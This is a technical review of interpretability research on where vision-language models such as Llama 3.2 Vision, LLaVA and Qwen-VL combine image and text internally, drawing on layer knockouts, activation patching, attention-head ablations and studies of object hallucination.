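Interventions show where a model needs the image. Palacios and colleagues also examined where an image and a description of it lead to similar internal states. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same question, one with the picture and one with a caption in its place, and recorded the last token's state at every layer. Their measure, information imbalance, tests whether prompts that are neighbours in one set of states are also neighbours in the other.

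For each prompt i, take its nearest neighbour among the image versions. Then rank all the caption versions by their distance from prompt i's caption version, and let rᵢ be the rank of that same neighbour. With N prompts, the imbalance from image to text is

Δ(image → text) = (2 / N²) Σᵢ rᵢ

If the two sets of states are unrelated, the neighbour's average rank is N/2, the ranks sum to N²/2, and Δ is 1. If every nearest neighbour is the same in both sets, each rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to 0. With 3,000 prompts and an average rank of 300, Δ is 0.2. The measure is useful because swapping the roles of image and text can change Δ. If image states predict text neighbours worse than text states predict image neighbours, the text states hold information that the image states lack.

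The table sets the results beside those of the skipping experiments, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Skipping five layers hurts most around | Image and caption states most alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8 (0.25) | 6–13 (0.19–0.41) |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 12 (0.38) | 8–13 (0.25–0.41) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 36 | 16 (0.44) | 16–22 (0.44–0.61) |

The two methods agree well within each model, although one removes information and the other only compares states. The alignment was much stronger after instruction tuning than before. In OneVision's later layers, text states predicted image states better than the reverse, so the model's states for a caption still held some information that its states for the picture lacked.

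These results come from the last token, and results at the image positions differ. Palacios and colleagues compared average image states with average caption states in LLaVA-7B, using Δ averaged over both directions, where a lower value means greater similarity. When both sets of states came from middle layers, Δ was 0.47 before instruction tuning and 0.33 after. When both came from late layers, it was 0.13 before and 0.14 after. Instruction tuning changed the middle layers most, but the image positions resembled text most in the late layers both before and after it. The depth at which image and text align in this model therefore depends on which positions one measures.

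Measures called "fusion" can differ even more than this. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) compares image states with and without injected text and calls them fused from the first layer where their cosine similarity reaches 0.95. By this definition, Gemma-3-4B fuses at layer 1 and Qwen3-VL-4B never does. But a similarity near 1 may only mean that the injected text barely changed the image states, so these results can't be compared with those of the knockouts.

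### Are the middle layers the site of fusion in both designs?

In the cross-attention design, the 90-billion-parameter Llama did nearly as well as normal with only its middle cross-attention layers active, but badly with only the outer ones active. Similar tests on concatenation models gave similar results. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept most of its score with eight selected layers open, as described above. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that a model described pictures about as well as usual when other tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40.

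In both designs, a minority of the layers seems able to supply nearly all the visual information that the usual benchmarks require, and that minority does not include the layers close to the output. The architecture alone does not guarantee this, since Llama has cross-attention layers almost up to the output and a concatenation model can attend to its image tokens at any layer.

The stronger claim, that both designs combine image and text at the same depth, is harder to support. The range that worked in Llama-90B runs from layer 10 to layer 65 of 100, a relative depth of 0.10 to 0.65. All three ranges in the table fit inside it, but so would almost any range away from the two ends of the model. Among the concatenation models, InternVL2's range ends at 0.41, before OneVision's begins at 0.44. If "the middle" is wide enough to include both, saying that Llama uses it too adds little. A more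 precise test would keep only three or four neighbouring cross-attention layers active in Llama-90B, move that group up through the model, and check whether performance peaks nearer to a relative depth of 0.25 or 0.5.

Palacios and colleagues also found that training only the middle layers of the language model worked better than training only the others. When they repeated the instruction tuning of LLaVA-7B but updated only layers 6 to 16, the model reached 98.9% of the fully tuned model's average score, compared with 93.7% when they updated all the other layers instead. For OneVision-4B, updating layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4% and updating the rest gave 98.0%. The advantage of the middle layers was largest on benchmarks that depend heavily on the image.

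However, the small size of the gap is better evidence of where fusion happens than its direction. In the LLaVA run that left the middle layers frozen, those layers still processed every input using the weights they had learned from text, and performance fell by only about 6%. LLaVA's middle layers can apparently handle most of the fusion of image and text without any training on images. OneVision's smaller loss does not support this conclusion, because an earlier training stage had already adapted the whole model to images.

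Both designs also seem to take up visual information as early as they can, though they can get it later if necessary. In the 11-billion-parameter Llama, the answer's probability began to fall when blocking reached the first cross-attention layers. Yet the 90-billion-parameter version lost little accuracy without the layers at indices 3 and 8. LLaVA shows the same pattern, with a large effect on probability and a small one on accuracy. The Llama evidence combines results from two models of very different size, so confirming the pattern would require measuring both probability and accuracy in one of them.

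### What else could set the depth?

An obvious possible explanation is that Meta froze Llama's text layers, while those of LLaVA and Qwen were trained on images. But this can't explain the difference between LLaVA and Qwen. The pattern in the middle layers also doesn't seem to depend on adapting the language model, because it appears in Llama-90B, whose text layers were frozen.

A concatenation model with a frozen language model is a better test. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* describes one in which a single trained matrix connects a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B. The image states came to match the language model's own features only around layer 18 of 26, a relative depth of 0.69. That is later than any range in the table, but it concerns the image positions, where LLaVA's alignment was also strongest in the late layers.

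This model may also be too weak to support firm conclusions. It scored 39.6% on GQA, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 62%, and Palacios and colleagues measured 39.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with no image. The frozen model does use its images to some extent, since it answered 73% of POPE's yes-or-no questions correctly. But it would help to know where fusion happens in a frozen concatenation model that answers questions as well as Llama does.

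Training data looks like a weaker explanation. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognise a dog's breed from the last token's state, using the same question for every image, then tested it with the question reworded. Where the classifier failed, the last token's state must have mixed information from the image with the wording of the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, rewording hardly affected accuracy in layers 1 to 4 but reduced it severely in the following layers. At layer 13, changing the verb lowered accuracy by about 40%. A version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3 showed much the same pattern across layers, although it had four times as many image tokens, different instruction data and a language model trained on different text.

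Qwen2-VL-7B gave a different curve. Rewording the question disrupted the classifier from layer 2 to layer 10 of 28, and the phase that Yu and Lee interpret as reasoning lasted longer than in LLaVA. They conclude that the language model's architecture sets the depth of each stage. That is plausible, but Qwen2-VL also differs from the LLaVA models in its tokenizer, image encoder and training data, and testing one model isn't enough to tell which difference matters.

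Their result also fits poorly with the view that Qwen combines image and text late. Yu and Lee put the start of integration in Qwen2-VL at layer 2, while Saporita and colleagues found that fusion in Qwen2.5-VL was delayed until the middle layers. The models are a generation apart, and the methods measure different things. New wording can shift the last token's state without any visual information arriving, whereas the knockout tests whether the answer needs that information to arrive in those layers. *FlowMM* (2025) supports late fusion. It reports that tokens in the shallow layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend mainly to their own kind, text or image, and that attention between the two becomes dominant in deeper layers. Shares of attention are rough evidence, as an earlier section explained.

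*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports a difference between model families. Song and colleagues set the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time in seven concatenation models. Performance fell sharply when they did this at a few layers in the first part of the network, and was mostly stable beyond layers 18 to 20. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and two other models, but not in Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL, it fell again at a deep layer, such as 29. They attribute this second drop to what they call a review, in which the model returns to the image before answering.

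Performance does drop when the image tokens are set to zero at layer 29, but this may not show that the model is using the image there. If nothing restores the tokens afterwards, a model that does well after losing the image at layer 20 has also managed without it at layer 29. The harm at layer 29 must then have another cause, perhaps that the zeros themselves disturb the remaining layers. In any case, this late review of the image comes much deeper than the second stage that Saporita and colleagues found in LLaVA, so the two should not be confused.

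Despite these doubts, most of the evidence fits the explanation that the language model sets the depth. OneVision-4B, which is built on Qwen3, combined image and text later than LLaVA and InternVL2 did, and Qwen2.5-VL combined them latest of Saporita and colleagues' three models. Comparing LLaVA-NeXT, which uses concatenation, with Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention, could test this explanation, because each comes in a version with 32 text layers from the Llama 3 family. If the language model sets the depth, knockouts should show fusion at about the same text layers in both. Their encoders would still differ. Tartaglini and colleagues note, for example, that Llama combines features from several layers of its encoder, while LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 take them from the last layer only.

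Llama can't combine image and text before its first cross-attention layer, so fusion "from the first cross-attention layers" may only reflect where those layers were placed. Placement doesn't explain why the middle layers matter most in Llama-90B, since Meta spaced the cross-attention layers evenly.

The placement of cross-attention layers could still affect how concentrated fusion is. Of the eight layers that Liu and colleagues found important in LLaVA-1.5-7B, six lie between layers 7 and 14. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B also has eight cross-attention layers, but only two of them, at indices 8 and 13, fall at the matching depth in its text layers. If Llama's text layers become able to use visual information at about the same depth as LLaVA's, some of the fusion at other depths may result from Meta's engineers spacing the cross-attention layers evenly.

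## Do the same kinds of attention heads carry image evidence into the answer?

Attention heads must carry visual information from the text tokens to the answer position before it can affect the next word. In a concatenation model, these are all self-attention heads. Llama 3.2 Vision also has cross-attention heads, which attend only to the image. The cross-attention heads make the largest direct contribution to the score of the answer supported by the image, but the self-attention heads matter about as much when their effects on later layers are included.

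### Images that contradict expectation

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, gave models statements to complete about pictures that show something unusual. In one picture an eagle sits on a pirate's shoulder, and a model that relies on what is typical will answer "parrot". Each picture therefore has two candidate answers, and a single number, the margin, measures the model's preference between them:

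margin = score of the image's answer − score of the expected answer

Both scores are logits, the values before the softmax, for the first token of each answer. The researchers kept an item only if the model gave the expected answer without the image, so an answer that matches the image is good evidence that the model used the image. This left 391 to 425 items per model from the main dataset, WHOOPS-AHA.

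The study covers eleven models, grouped into eight architectures. Only Llama 3.2 Vision 11B uses cross-attention. The other ten place image vectors in the sequence but produce them in different ways. Fuyu-8B, for example, has no image encoder and projects raw patches directly. LFM2-VL-3B also differs in its language model, which is made mostly of convolutional layers.

Llama gave the image's answer for 74.5% of the items, and the other models did so for between 64.1% and 81.6%. Two things affected how often this happened, and Vankadaru and DuTell modelled them as

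log-odds of the image's answer = a · log τ − b · π + c

where τ is the clarity of the image and π is the strength of the expectation, measured as the margin in favour of the expected answer when there is no image. For Llama, a was 0.22 and b was 0.24. Across the other ten models, a ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 and b from 0.09 to 0.24. These are tendencies only, since clarity and expectation together explained just 3 to 10% of the variation on new items.

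In Llama, as in most of the other models, the evidence came mainly from the object that contradicted the expectation. Greying out that object lowered Llama's margin by 0.61, greying out everything else lowered it by 0.19, and greying out an equal area elsewhere had no effect. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, Llama gave the answer that matched the image for 51.9% of the items, and restoring only the object raised this by 21 percentage points. The two designs therefore behave alike on this task, so it is reasonable to use it to compare their internals.

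### Finding where the evidence moves

Vankadaru and DuTell traced the evidence with activation patching. They ran the model on each picture and on a grayscale copy, which usually gives a lower margin because it lacks some of the evidence. They then inserted states from the grayscale run into the normal run and measured what share of the drop in margin this reproduced.

They did this for one group of positions at a time, in eight bands of layers that each cover an eighth of the network. In the first band, overwriting the image has to reproduce the whole drop, because everything later depends on it. In the last band, overwriting the answer position has to reproduce nearly all of it. The curves for the image and the answer position must therefore cross, and the crossing depth is the relative depth where they do. The table shows the share of the drop that overwriting each group of positions reproduced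 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in Llama. "Other text" means the prompt's text tokens except the answer position.

| Band starts at | LLaVA: image | LLaVA: other text | LLaVA: answer position | Llama: image | Llama: other text | Llama: answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
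| 0.375 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 0.875 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

A row can add up to more than 1 because the same evidence can be in several places at once as it moves. The answer-position columns are fairly similar, but the image columns differ. A quarter of the way through, LLaVA still depends on the image positions for nearly all its evidence, whereas Llama's text has already permanently taken up about 0.3 of the evidence.

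Llama crossed earliest, at a depth of 0.53. The other ten models crossed between 0.55 and 0.74. These depths are later than most of the fusion depths because they show where evidence reaches the answer position, and other text tokens can take it up first.

### What counts as the image in Llama

Because Llama has no image positions to overwrite, Vankadaru and DuTell replaced the visual features that its cross-attention layers use, from the start of the band to the end of the model. Overwriting a single band in LLaVA has a similar effect, because each layer builds on the states before it, so the layers after the band also work with the grayscale picture. In both designs, the text has access to the normal picture up to a certain depth and to the grayscale copy after that, so the crossing has much the same meaning.

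It is less precise in Llama, however, because the image curve can fall only at cross-attention layers, which are five layers apart. When the researchers patched from one layer at a time instead of in bands, Llama crossed at 0.59, just after the cross-attention layer at index 23. The 95% interval ran from 0.58 to 0.70, and the next cross-attention layer is at about 0.70. InstructBLIP-7B and Idefics2 crossed at 0.60 and 0.61 in this test, so Llama's lead was much smaller than the gap between its cross-attention layers.

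The order of the models also depends on which picture supplies the replacement states. Each question in ViLP, another of the datasets, has one picture that fits the expectation and two that contradict it. The researchers inserted states from the fitting picture into the run on a contradicting one, using items where the model's answer had matched the image.

| Model | Grayscale copy, bands | Grayscale copy, single layers | Different picture, bands |
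|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Idefics2-8B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.57 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 0.59 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Emu3-Chat | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.73 | 0.77 | – |
| Fuyu-8B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

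With a different picture, Llama came fifth of eight. Model size can also shift the crossing. InstructBLIP-13B crossed at 0.45 with the grayscale copy, earlier than Llama and well before its own 7-billion-parameter version. Llama's first place is therefore not evidence that cross-attention delivers visual information to the answer sooner.

In Llama, each of the eight bands has exactly one cross-attention layer, so subtracting each image value from the one before it gives the share of the effect that depends on each layer.

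| Cross-attention layer (index) | 3 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 28 | 33 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale copy | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Different picture | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With the grayscale copy, the effect is spread over all eight layers. With a different picture, the first three layers hardly matter and the layer at index 33 matters most. This difference might mean that colour enters earlier than an object's identity, but the two tests also used different datasets and prompts. The shares also depend on the order of replacement, because each share measures the effect of giving one more layer the original picture when all the earlier layers already have it.

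In the smaller Llama, giving just the last two cross-attention layers the different picture changed the preferred answer for 43% of the items. This is surprising because Palacios and colleagues found that the 90-billion-parameter Llama did nearly as well as normal without any cross-attention beyond a relative depth of 0.65. Both results can be true, since a model may not need its late layers when earlier ones have already supplied the evidence, but contradictory evidence in those late layers can still change its answer. The models also differ in size.

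### The twenty most important heads

Vankadaru and DuTell next looked for the heads that add the evidence to the answer position. They measured how far each head's output there pushed the final score towards the image's answer and away from the expected one. This method, direct logit attribution, applies the idea of the logit lens to a single head. For Llama's cross-attention heads, they multiplied the result by the layer's gate.

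They chose the top 20 heads using half of the items and tested them on the other half, replacing each head's output at the answer position with its average over the first half. The head then still contributes something typical, but nothing specific to the picture. In Llama, this changed 6.5% of the image-based answers to the expected answer, compared with at most 1.9% for 20 random heads from the same layers. The figures for the other models were:

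| Model | Image-based answers reversed | Random heads, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Idefics2-8B | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Fuyu-8B | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| Emu3-Chat | 25.2% | 6.5% |

Llama is within this range, near the bottom. The comparison also favours models with few heads, because 20 heads are 7.8% of LFM2-VL's 256 but only 1.6% of Llama's 1,280. In Gemma-3, the method seems to have failed, because it chose ten heads in the first layer. A different ranking, described below, found 20 heads in that model whose removal reversed 7.4%.

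Reversing only a few answers doesn't mean that attention heads are unimportant. In their study of ten concatenation models, Kim and colleagues first blocked one head at a time from the image. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. They then blocked many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + b

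Each x is 1 if a head has access to the image and 0 if it does not, and θ is that head's contribution. On average, this sum explained more than 77% of the variation in every model. The important heads were in the middle and late layers. Removing the answer's support took many more heads than restoring it, especially in larger models, which suggests that some heads duplicate others' work. A small effect from ablating 20 heads could therefore mean that the remaining heads compensated. Kim and colleagues did not include a cross-attention model, so it is unclear whether Llama has as many redundant heads.

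The heads that Vankadaru and DuTell identified also contribute when the image agrees with the model's prior. Removing the same 20 heads from Llama lowered the margin by 0.42 for pictures that matched its prior, compared with 0.71 for pictures that contradicted it. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, so these heads seem to be part of the normal route from image to answer.

### Cross-attention heads and self-attention heads in Llama

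When Vankadaru and DuTell ranked all 1,280 of Llama's heads together, 13 of the top 20 were cross-attention heads. Only 256 of the heads are cross-attention heads, so one would expect about four in the top 20 if the kind of head made no difference. Eight of the 13 were in the layer at index 33, three were at index 28 and two at index 38. The other seven heads in the top 20 were self-attention heads in layers 35 to 39.

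Cross-attention heads accounted for 0.65 of the positive attribution, which is the total push towards the image's answer. This figure presumably covers all the cross-attention heads, because the top 20 heads of both kinds together accounted for only 0.37.

The ablations show that these heads affect the answer, even though their gates were tiny, between −0.0085 and 0.0067. A small gate doesn't mean that a cross-attention layer adds almost nothing to the text, because the layer's other matrices can have large values, as in the Flamingo example. A negative gate doesn't mean suppression either, because reversing the signs in the output matrix would cancel it.

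Direct attribution has a blind spot, however. It counts what a head adds to the final score but ignores what later layers do with the head's output. The researchers therefore made a second ranking, which estimates the total effect of replacing a head's output o with its average ō:

estimated effect = gradient of the margin with respect to o · (ō − o)

The gradient measures how much the margin would change with a small change in o, including effects through all later layers. For Llama, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects of removing single heads. The table shows the share of image-based answers that each ablation reversed, with the highest result for random heads in brackets.

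| Heads removed from Llama | Ranked by direct attribution | Ranked by estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20 of either kind | 6.5% (1.9%) | 7.7% (3.8%) |
| Best 20 cross-attention heads | 7.8% (2.6%) | 7.7% (3.2%) |
| Best 20 self-attention heads | 1.9% (0.6%) | 9.0% (2.6%) |

By the first ranking, the cross-attention heads seem to carry nearly all the image evidence. Removing the best 20 lowered the margin by 0.87, compared with 0.06 for the best 20 self-attention heads. By the second ranking, the two kinds matter about equally. The gap between 7.7% and 9.0% is only about two answers, because the test half had roughly 155 image-based answers. The top 20 heads in the second ranking included ten of each kind and tended to be earlier in the network, with a median layer of 23 instead of 33.

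A self-attention head can affect the answer without carrying any visual information. For example, a head at layer 20 might bring the meaning of the question to the answer position, where the cross-attention layer at index 23 uses it to select the right part of the image. Removing that head would make the answer worse even though all the visual evidence came through cross-attention.

But some of Llama's self-attention heads must also carry visual evidence. Overwriting the text tokens other than the answer position reproduced up to 0.36 of the effect of the grayscale copy and up to 0.43 of the effect of a different picture, and only self-attention can move information from those tokens to the answer position. Llama's use of this text-mediated route was not unusual. With a different picture, the corresponding figure was 0.60 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.23 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.04 for Fuyu.

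Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that this route carries more in Llama than in LLaVA-1.5 because every text token in Llama has direct access to the image. That can't be the full explanation, since every text token after the image in LLaVA also has direct access to it.

Strengthening the heads worked less well than removing them. Tripling the part of each cross-attention head's output that differed from its average switched Llama from the expected answer to the image's answer on 20.5% of the 44 test items it had got wrong. Doing the same to random heads switched up to 13.6%. On ViLP, strengthening the cross-attention heads switched 9.5%, barely more than the 7.9% for random heads, and Llama also lost 3% of its image-based answers. The cross-attention heads therefore aren't a simple way to control how much Llama relies on the picture.

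### A test that Llama has no place for

Vankadaru and DuTell also asked what form the evidence takes before it leaves the image positions. They found the 256 directions along which the states at those positions varied most from picture to picture, then removed them at three depths between half and three quarters of the way through the model. In the three LLaVA models, this reversed 34 to 42% of the image-based answers but only 3 to 5% of the expected ones. Removing 256 random directions reversed almost no answers of either kind. Of the six other architectures they tested, all but Gemma-3-12B and Idefics2 met every criterion.

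This test was not possible on Llama because its visual features stay outside the token sequence and do not change from layer to layer. Removing directions from those features before some of the cross-attention layers use them would test how the image encoder and its projection represent the evidence. In LLaVA, the test concerns states that the language model has already processed for at least 16 layers. The missing result therefore does not show that Llama failed the test or that its visual evidence takes a different form.

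### An earlier comparison of BLIP and LLaVA

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) compared cross-attention heads with self-attention heads, using BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, uses cross-attention layers in a text encoder to help answer questions. They concluded that the two kinds of heads have different functions.

Like Salazar and colleagues, they patched between pairs of pictures, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The question named two answers, such as "puppy" and "goat", and they looked for the heads whose states restored the first picture's answer in the run on the second. They also did this with altered text, replacing the two options with unrelated ones. The tasks covered objects and actions, the condition of objects, and facial expressions.

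A head counted as universal if its effect was consistently at least two standard deviations above the average across tasks. BLIP had three such cross-attention heads, and the researchers assigned each a function from its attention maps:

- Head 0 in layer 3 gave most of its attention to the object that the word named, which they call object detection. For facial expressions, it focused on the mouth.
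- Head 3 in layer 5 mostly avoided the named object, which they call object suppression.
- Head 11 in layer 0 gave less attention to a few uninformative patches that dominate the average attention map. They call this outlier suppression.

In LLaVA, all seven self-attention heads that mattered for both altered pictures and altered text performed outlier suppression. The researchers conclude that cross-attention heads link words to parts of the picture, while LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

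The comparison is uneven, however, because the maps for BLIP show attention from the word for the correct answer, such as "puppy", while those for LLaVA show attention from "Assistant:" at the end of the prompt. A head is much more likely to link the word "puppy" to the patches that show a puppy than to link a role marker to them. LLaVA also had 12 universal heads, all in layers 14 to 20, that mattered only when the picture changed. These seem the most likely to link words to objects, but the researchers left them out when they assigned functions.

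Other findings weaken the conclusion about LLaVA. Kim and colleagues found that a head's attention to the image does not necessarily reflect its contribution to the answer, so an attention map is an unreliable guide to what a head does. Vankadaru and DuTell show three examples in which their top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 do attend to the contradicting object, although they chose those examples as illustrations. One of these 20, head 27 in layer 31, is also among the seven that Golovanevsky and colleagues describe as suppressing outliers, so the same head can apparently spread its attention over the image and still push the answer towards what the image shows.

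BLIP is also an imperfect stand-in for Flamingo and Llama. Its cross-attention layers are in an encoder that processes the whole question at once, without a causal mask, and a separate decoder then produces the answer. The researchers therefore patched BLIP at a word in the question, not at the position from which the model predicts its next word. BLIP's text encoder also has ungated cross-attention in every layer, and Salesforce trained it together with the image encoder. According to Meta's report, Llama's language model stayed frozen while Meta trained the cross-attention layers.

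A fairer test of head functions would compare Llama's heads at indices 28 and 33 with LLaVA's most important heads, using the same pictures and the answer position in both models. Blocking only each head's attention to the object's patches and measuring the change in the margin would then show whether the head needs those patches, without relying on an attention map.

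## Do errors about the image arise in the same place?

Where errors arise doesn't seem to depend on how the image enters the language model. Two studies compared Llama 3.2 Vision with concatenation models, one on questions about absent objects and the other on reading scatter plots. In both, the concatenation models differed from each other about as much as they differed from Llama.

### Questions about absent objects

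A vision-language model hallucinates an object when it reports something that is not in the picture. As in the previous section, the error is often an object that usually appears with something in the picture, such as a chair with a dining table. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination*, Liu and colleagues looked for the source of these errors in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and four concatenation models. They tested each model on 1,000 questions from the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

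They used the patching method described earlier, which adds noise to the visual features and then restores one component at a time (the attention or feed-forward part of one layer). A component's indirect effect (IE) is the change in Δ from restoring it, where Δ is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's.

They then compared each component's average effect on questions the model had answered correctly with its average effect on questions where the model had hallucinated. They counted a component as significant if the two averages differed reliably and by more than 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the effect was larger on correct answers (positive d), they assigned the component to the "visual grounding pathway", and if it was larger on hallucinated ones (negative d), to the "hallucination pathway".

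| Model | Components tested | Grounding | Hallucination | Hallucination share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 | 46% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 80 | 11 | 20 | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 | 22% |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 | 36% |

All five models have both kinds of component. Llama has the largest share of hallucination components, but LLaVA's share is almost as large, so cross-attention is not needed to explain Llama's.

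Llama's strongest grounding component is the attention part of its first cross-attention layer, at index 3 (d = 0.91). Liu and colleagues treat this result as a check on the method. The three strongest hallucination components are in ordinary language layers, at indices 7, 16 and 19. If Meta kept those layers frozen, their weights come entirely from training on text, which would fit the idea that false answers come from expectations learned from language.

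However, Llama's third strongest grounding component is the feed-forward part of index 1 (d = 0.86), even though any component before index 3 should have an indirect effect of exactly zero. Shifted labels probably don't explain this, because the study's depth figures match the usual numbering of the 40 layers. Perhaps the noise also reached the text states, for example through the image placeholder. If so, some of Llama's 31 significant components may reflect damage to the text rather than to the image.

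### What the two pathways do

The measurements don't fully support the names of the pathways. Suppose restoring a component always undoes half of the noise's effect on Δ. On a question the model answers correctly, Δ might be 2 in the normal run, 0 with noise and 1 after the restoration, which gives an indirect effect of +1. On a question where it hallucinates, the normal run favours the wrong answer, so the values might be −2, 0 and −1, which gives an effect of −1. The component carries the model's decision in both cases, but its effect changes sign.

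Liu and colleagues found this change of sign in the grounding pathway of every model. In Llama, the average effect of a grounding component was +0.13 on correct answers and −0.07 on false ones. They conclude that the grounding components follow the model's non-visual expectations when it hallucinates. The simpler reading is that these components carry whatever answer the model is about to give, in which case the change of sign does little to explain why the answer is wrong.

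The name "hallucination pathway" is even less accurate. When a model had answered a question wrongly, restoring one of the pathway's components moved the score slightly towards the correct answer on average in four of the five models, including Llama (+0.06). Components that drive the error should do the opposite. Patching therefore doesn't establish what these components do. The evidence for their role has to come from suppressing them, which the study did later.

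Liu and colleagues also restored all the components of a pathway together and divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the individual effects:

|IE(pathway)| / Σᵢ |IE(Cᵢ)|

The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, averaging 0.32, and Llama's values were between 0.22 and 0.30. The paper takes this as evidence that the components duplicate one another's information, but opposite effects also lower the ratio. Two components with effects of +1 and −1 could have a joint effect of zero without sharing any information, and each pathway contains both positive and negative effects.

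### Is the organisation shared?

Liu and colleagues argue that the models share an organisation that comes from vision-language training rather than from the architecture. In their account, hallucination components are concentrated in early layers and near both ends of the network, while grounding components are concentrated in the middle and late layers.

Finding two groups is weak evidence for this, because the method sorts components by the sign of a difference. With 56 to 96 components per model, some differences will usually be positive and some negative. How the groups are arranged across depth is more informative, but the argument that the models share this arrangement is based on a lack of significant differences. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gave p-values from 0.23 to 1.00 for the six pairs of models tested.

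Such a test can easily miss a large difference when there are so few components. For example, if nine of Qwen3-VL's 12 hallucination components (75%) but only two of InternVL3-8B's six (33%) were in the first half of the network, Fisher's test would still give p = 0.14.

Llama's strongest components don't fit the shared pattern well either. Its top three grounding components are all in the first third of the network, at relative depths of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.31. LLaVA's are between 0.55 and 0.65, and InternVL3-8B's are between 0.70 and 0.81. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-14B each have one of their top three in the first layer, but only Llama has all three in the first third.

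The layer-by-layer comparison gives no support for a shared organisation. Liu and colleagues rescaled each model's layers to relative depth and correlated the profiles of d:

| Pair | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen3-VL | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| Llama and LLaVA | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.28 |
| Llama and InternVL3-8B | −0.33 | −0.47 to −0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL and LLaVA | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
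| Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.42 |
| LLaVA and InternVL3-8B | −0.21 | −0.39 to −0.02 |

The strongest correlation, between Llama and InternVL3-8B, is negative, so Llama tends to have grounding components at depths where InternVL3-8B has hallucination components. LLaVA and InternVL3-8B are also negatively correlated, so Llama is not clearly an exception. Liu and colleagues report that even the two InternVL3 models are no more alike than models from different families.

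These results suggest that the design doesn't determine where the components are, but they don't show that training does, because the study never varied the training while keeping the model the same. Llama also fits the training explanation poorly. If its language layers were frozen, vision-language training can't have created the components in them, although it may have changed how they are used.

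### Why the logit lens failed on Llama

Liu and colleagues checked the pathway labels without patching by applying the logit lens to 200 questions per model and measuring how much each layer changed Δ. They expected grounding layers to raise the correct answer's score when the model was right and lower it when the model hallucinated, and hallucination layers to do the opposite.

| Model | Correct answers: grounding layers | Correct answers: hallucination layers | False answers: grounding layers | False answers: hallucination layers | d on false answers |
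|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.62 | −0.68 | −0.79 | +0.46 | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | +0.33 | +0.01 | −0.35 | +0.13 | −0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.14 | −0.29 | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.18 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.93 | −1.00 | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.76 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.31 | −0.06 | −0.22 | +0.05 | −1.25 |

On false answers, the difference between the two kinds of layers was significant in every model except Llama (p = 0.43). Liu and colleagues argue that Llama is an exception because its cross-attention layers sit between self-attention layers, so its layers don't form the single trajectory that the logit lens decodes.

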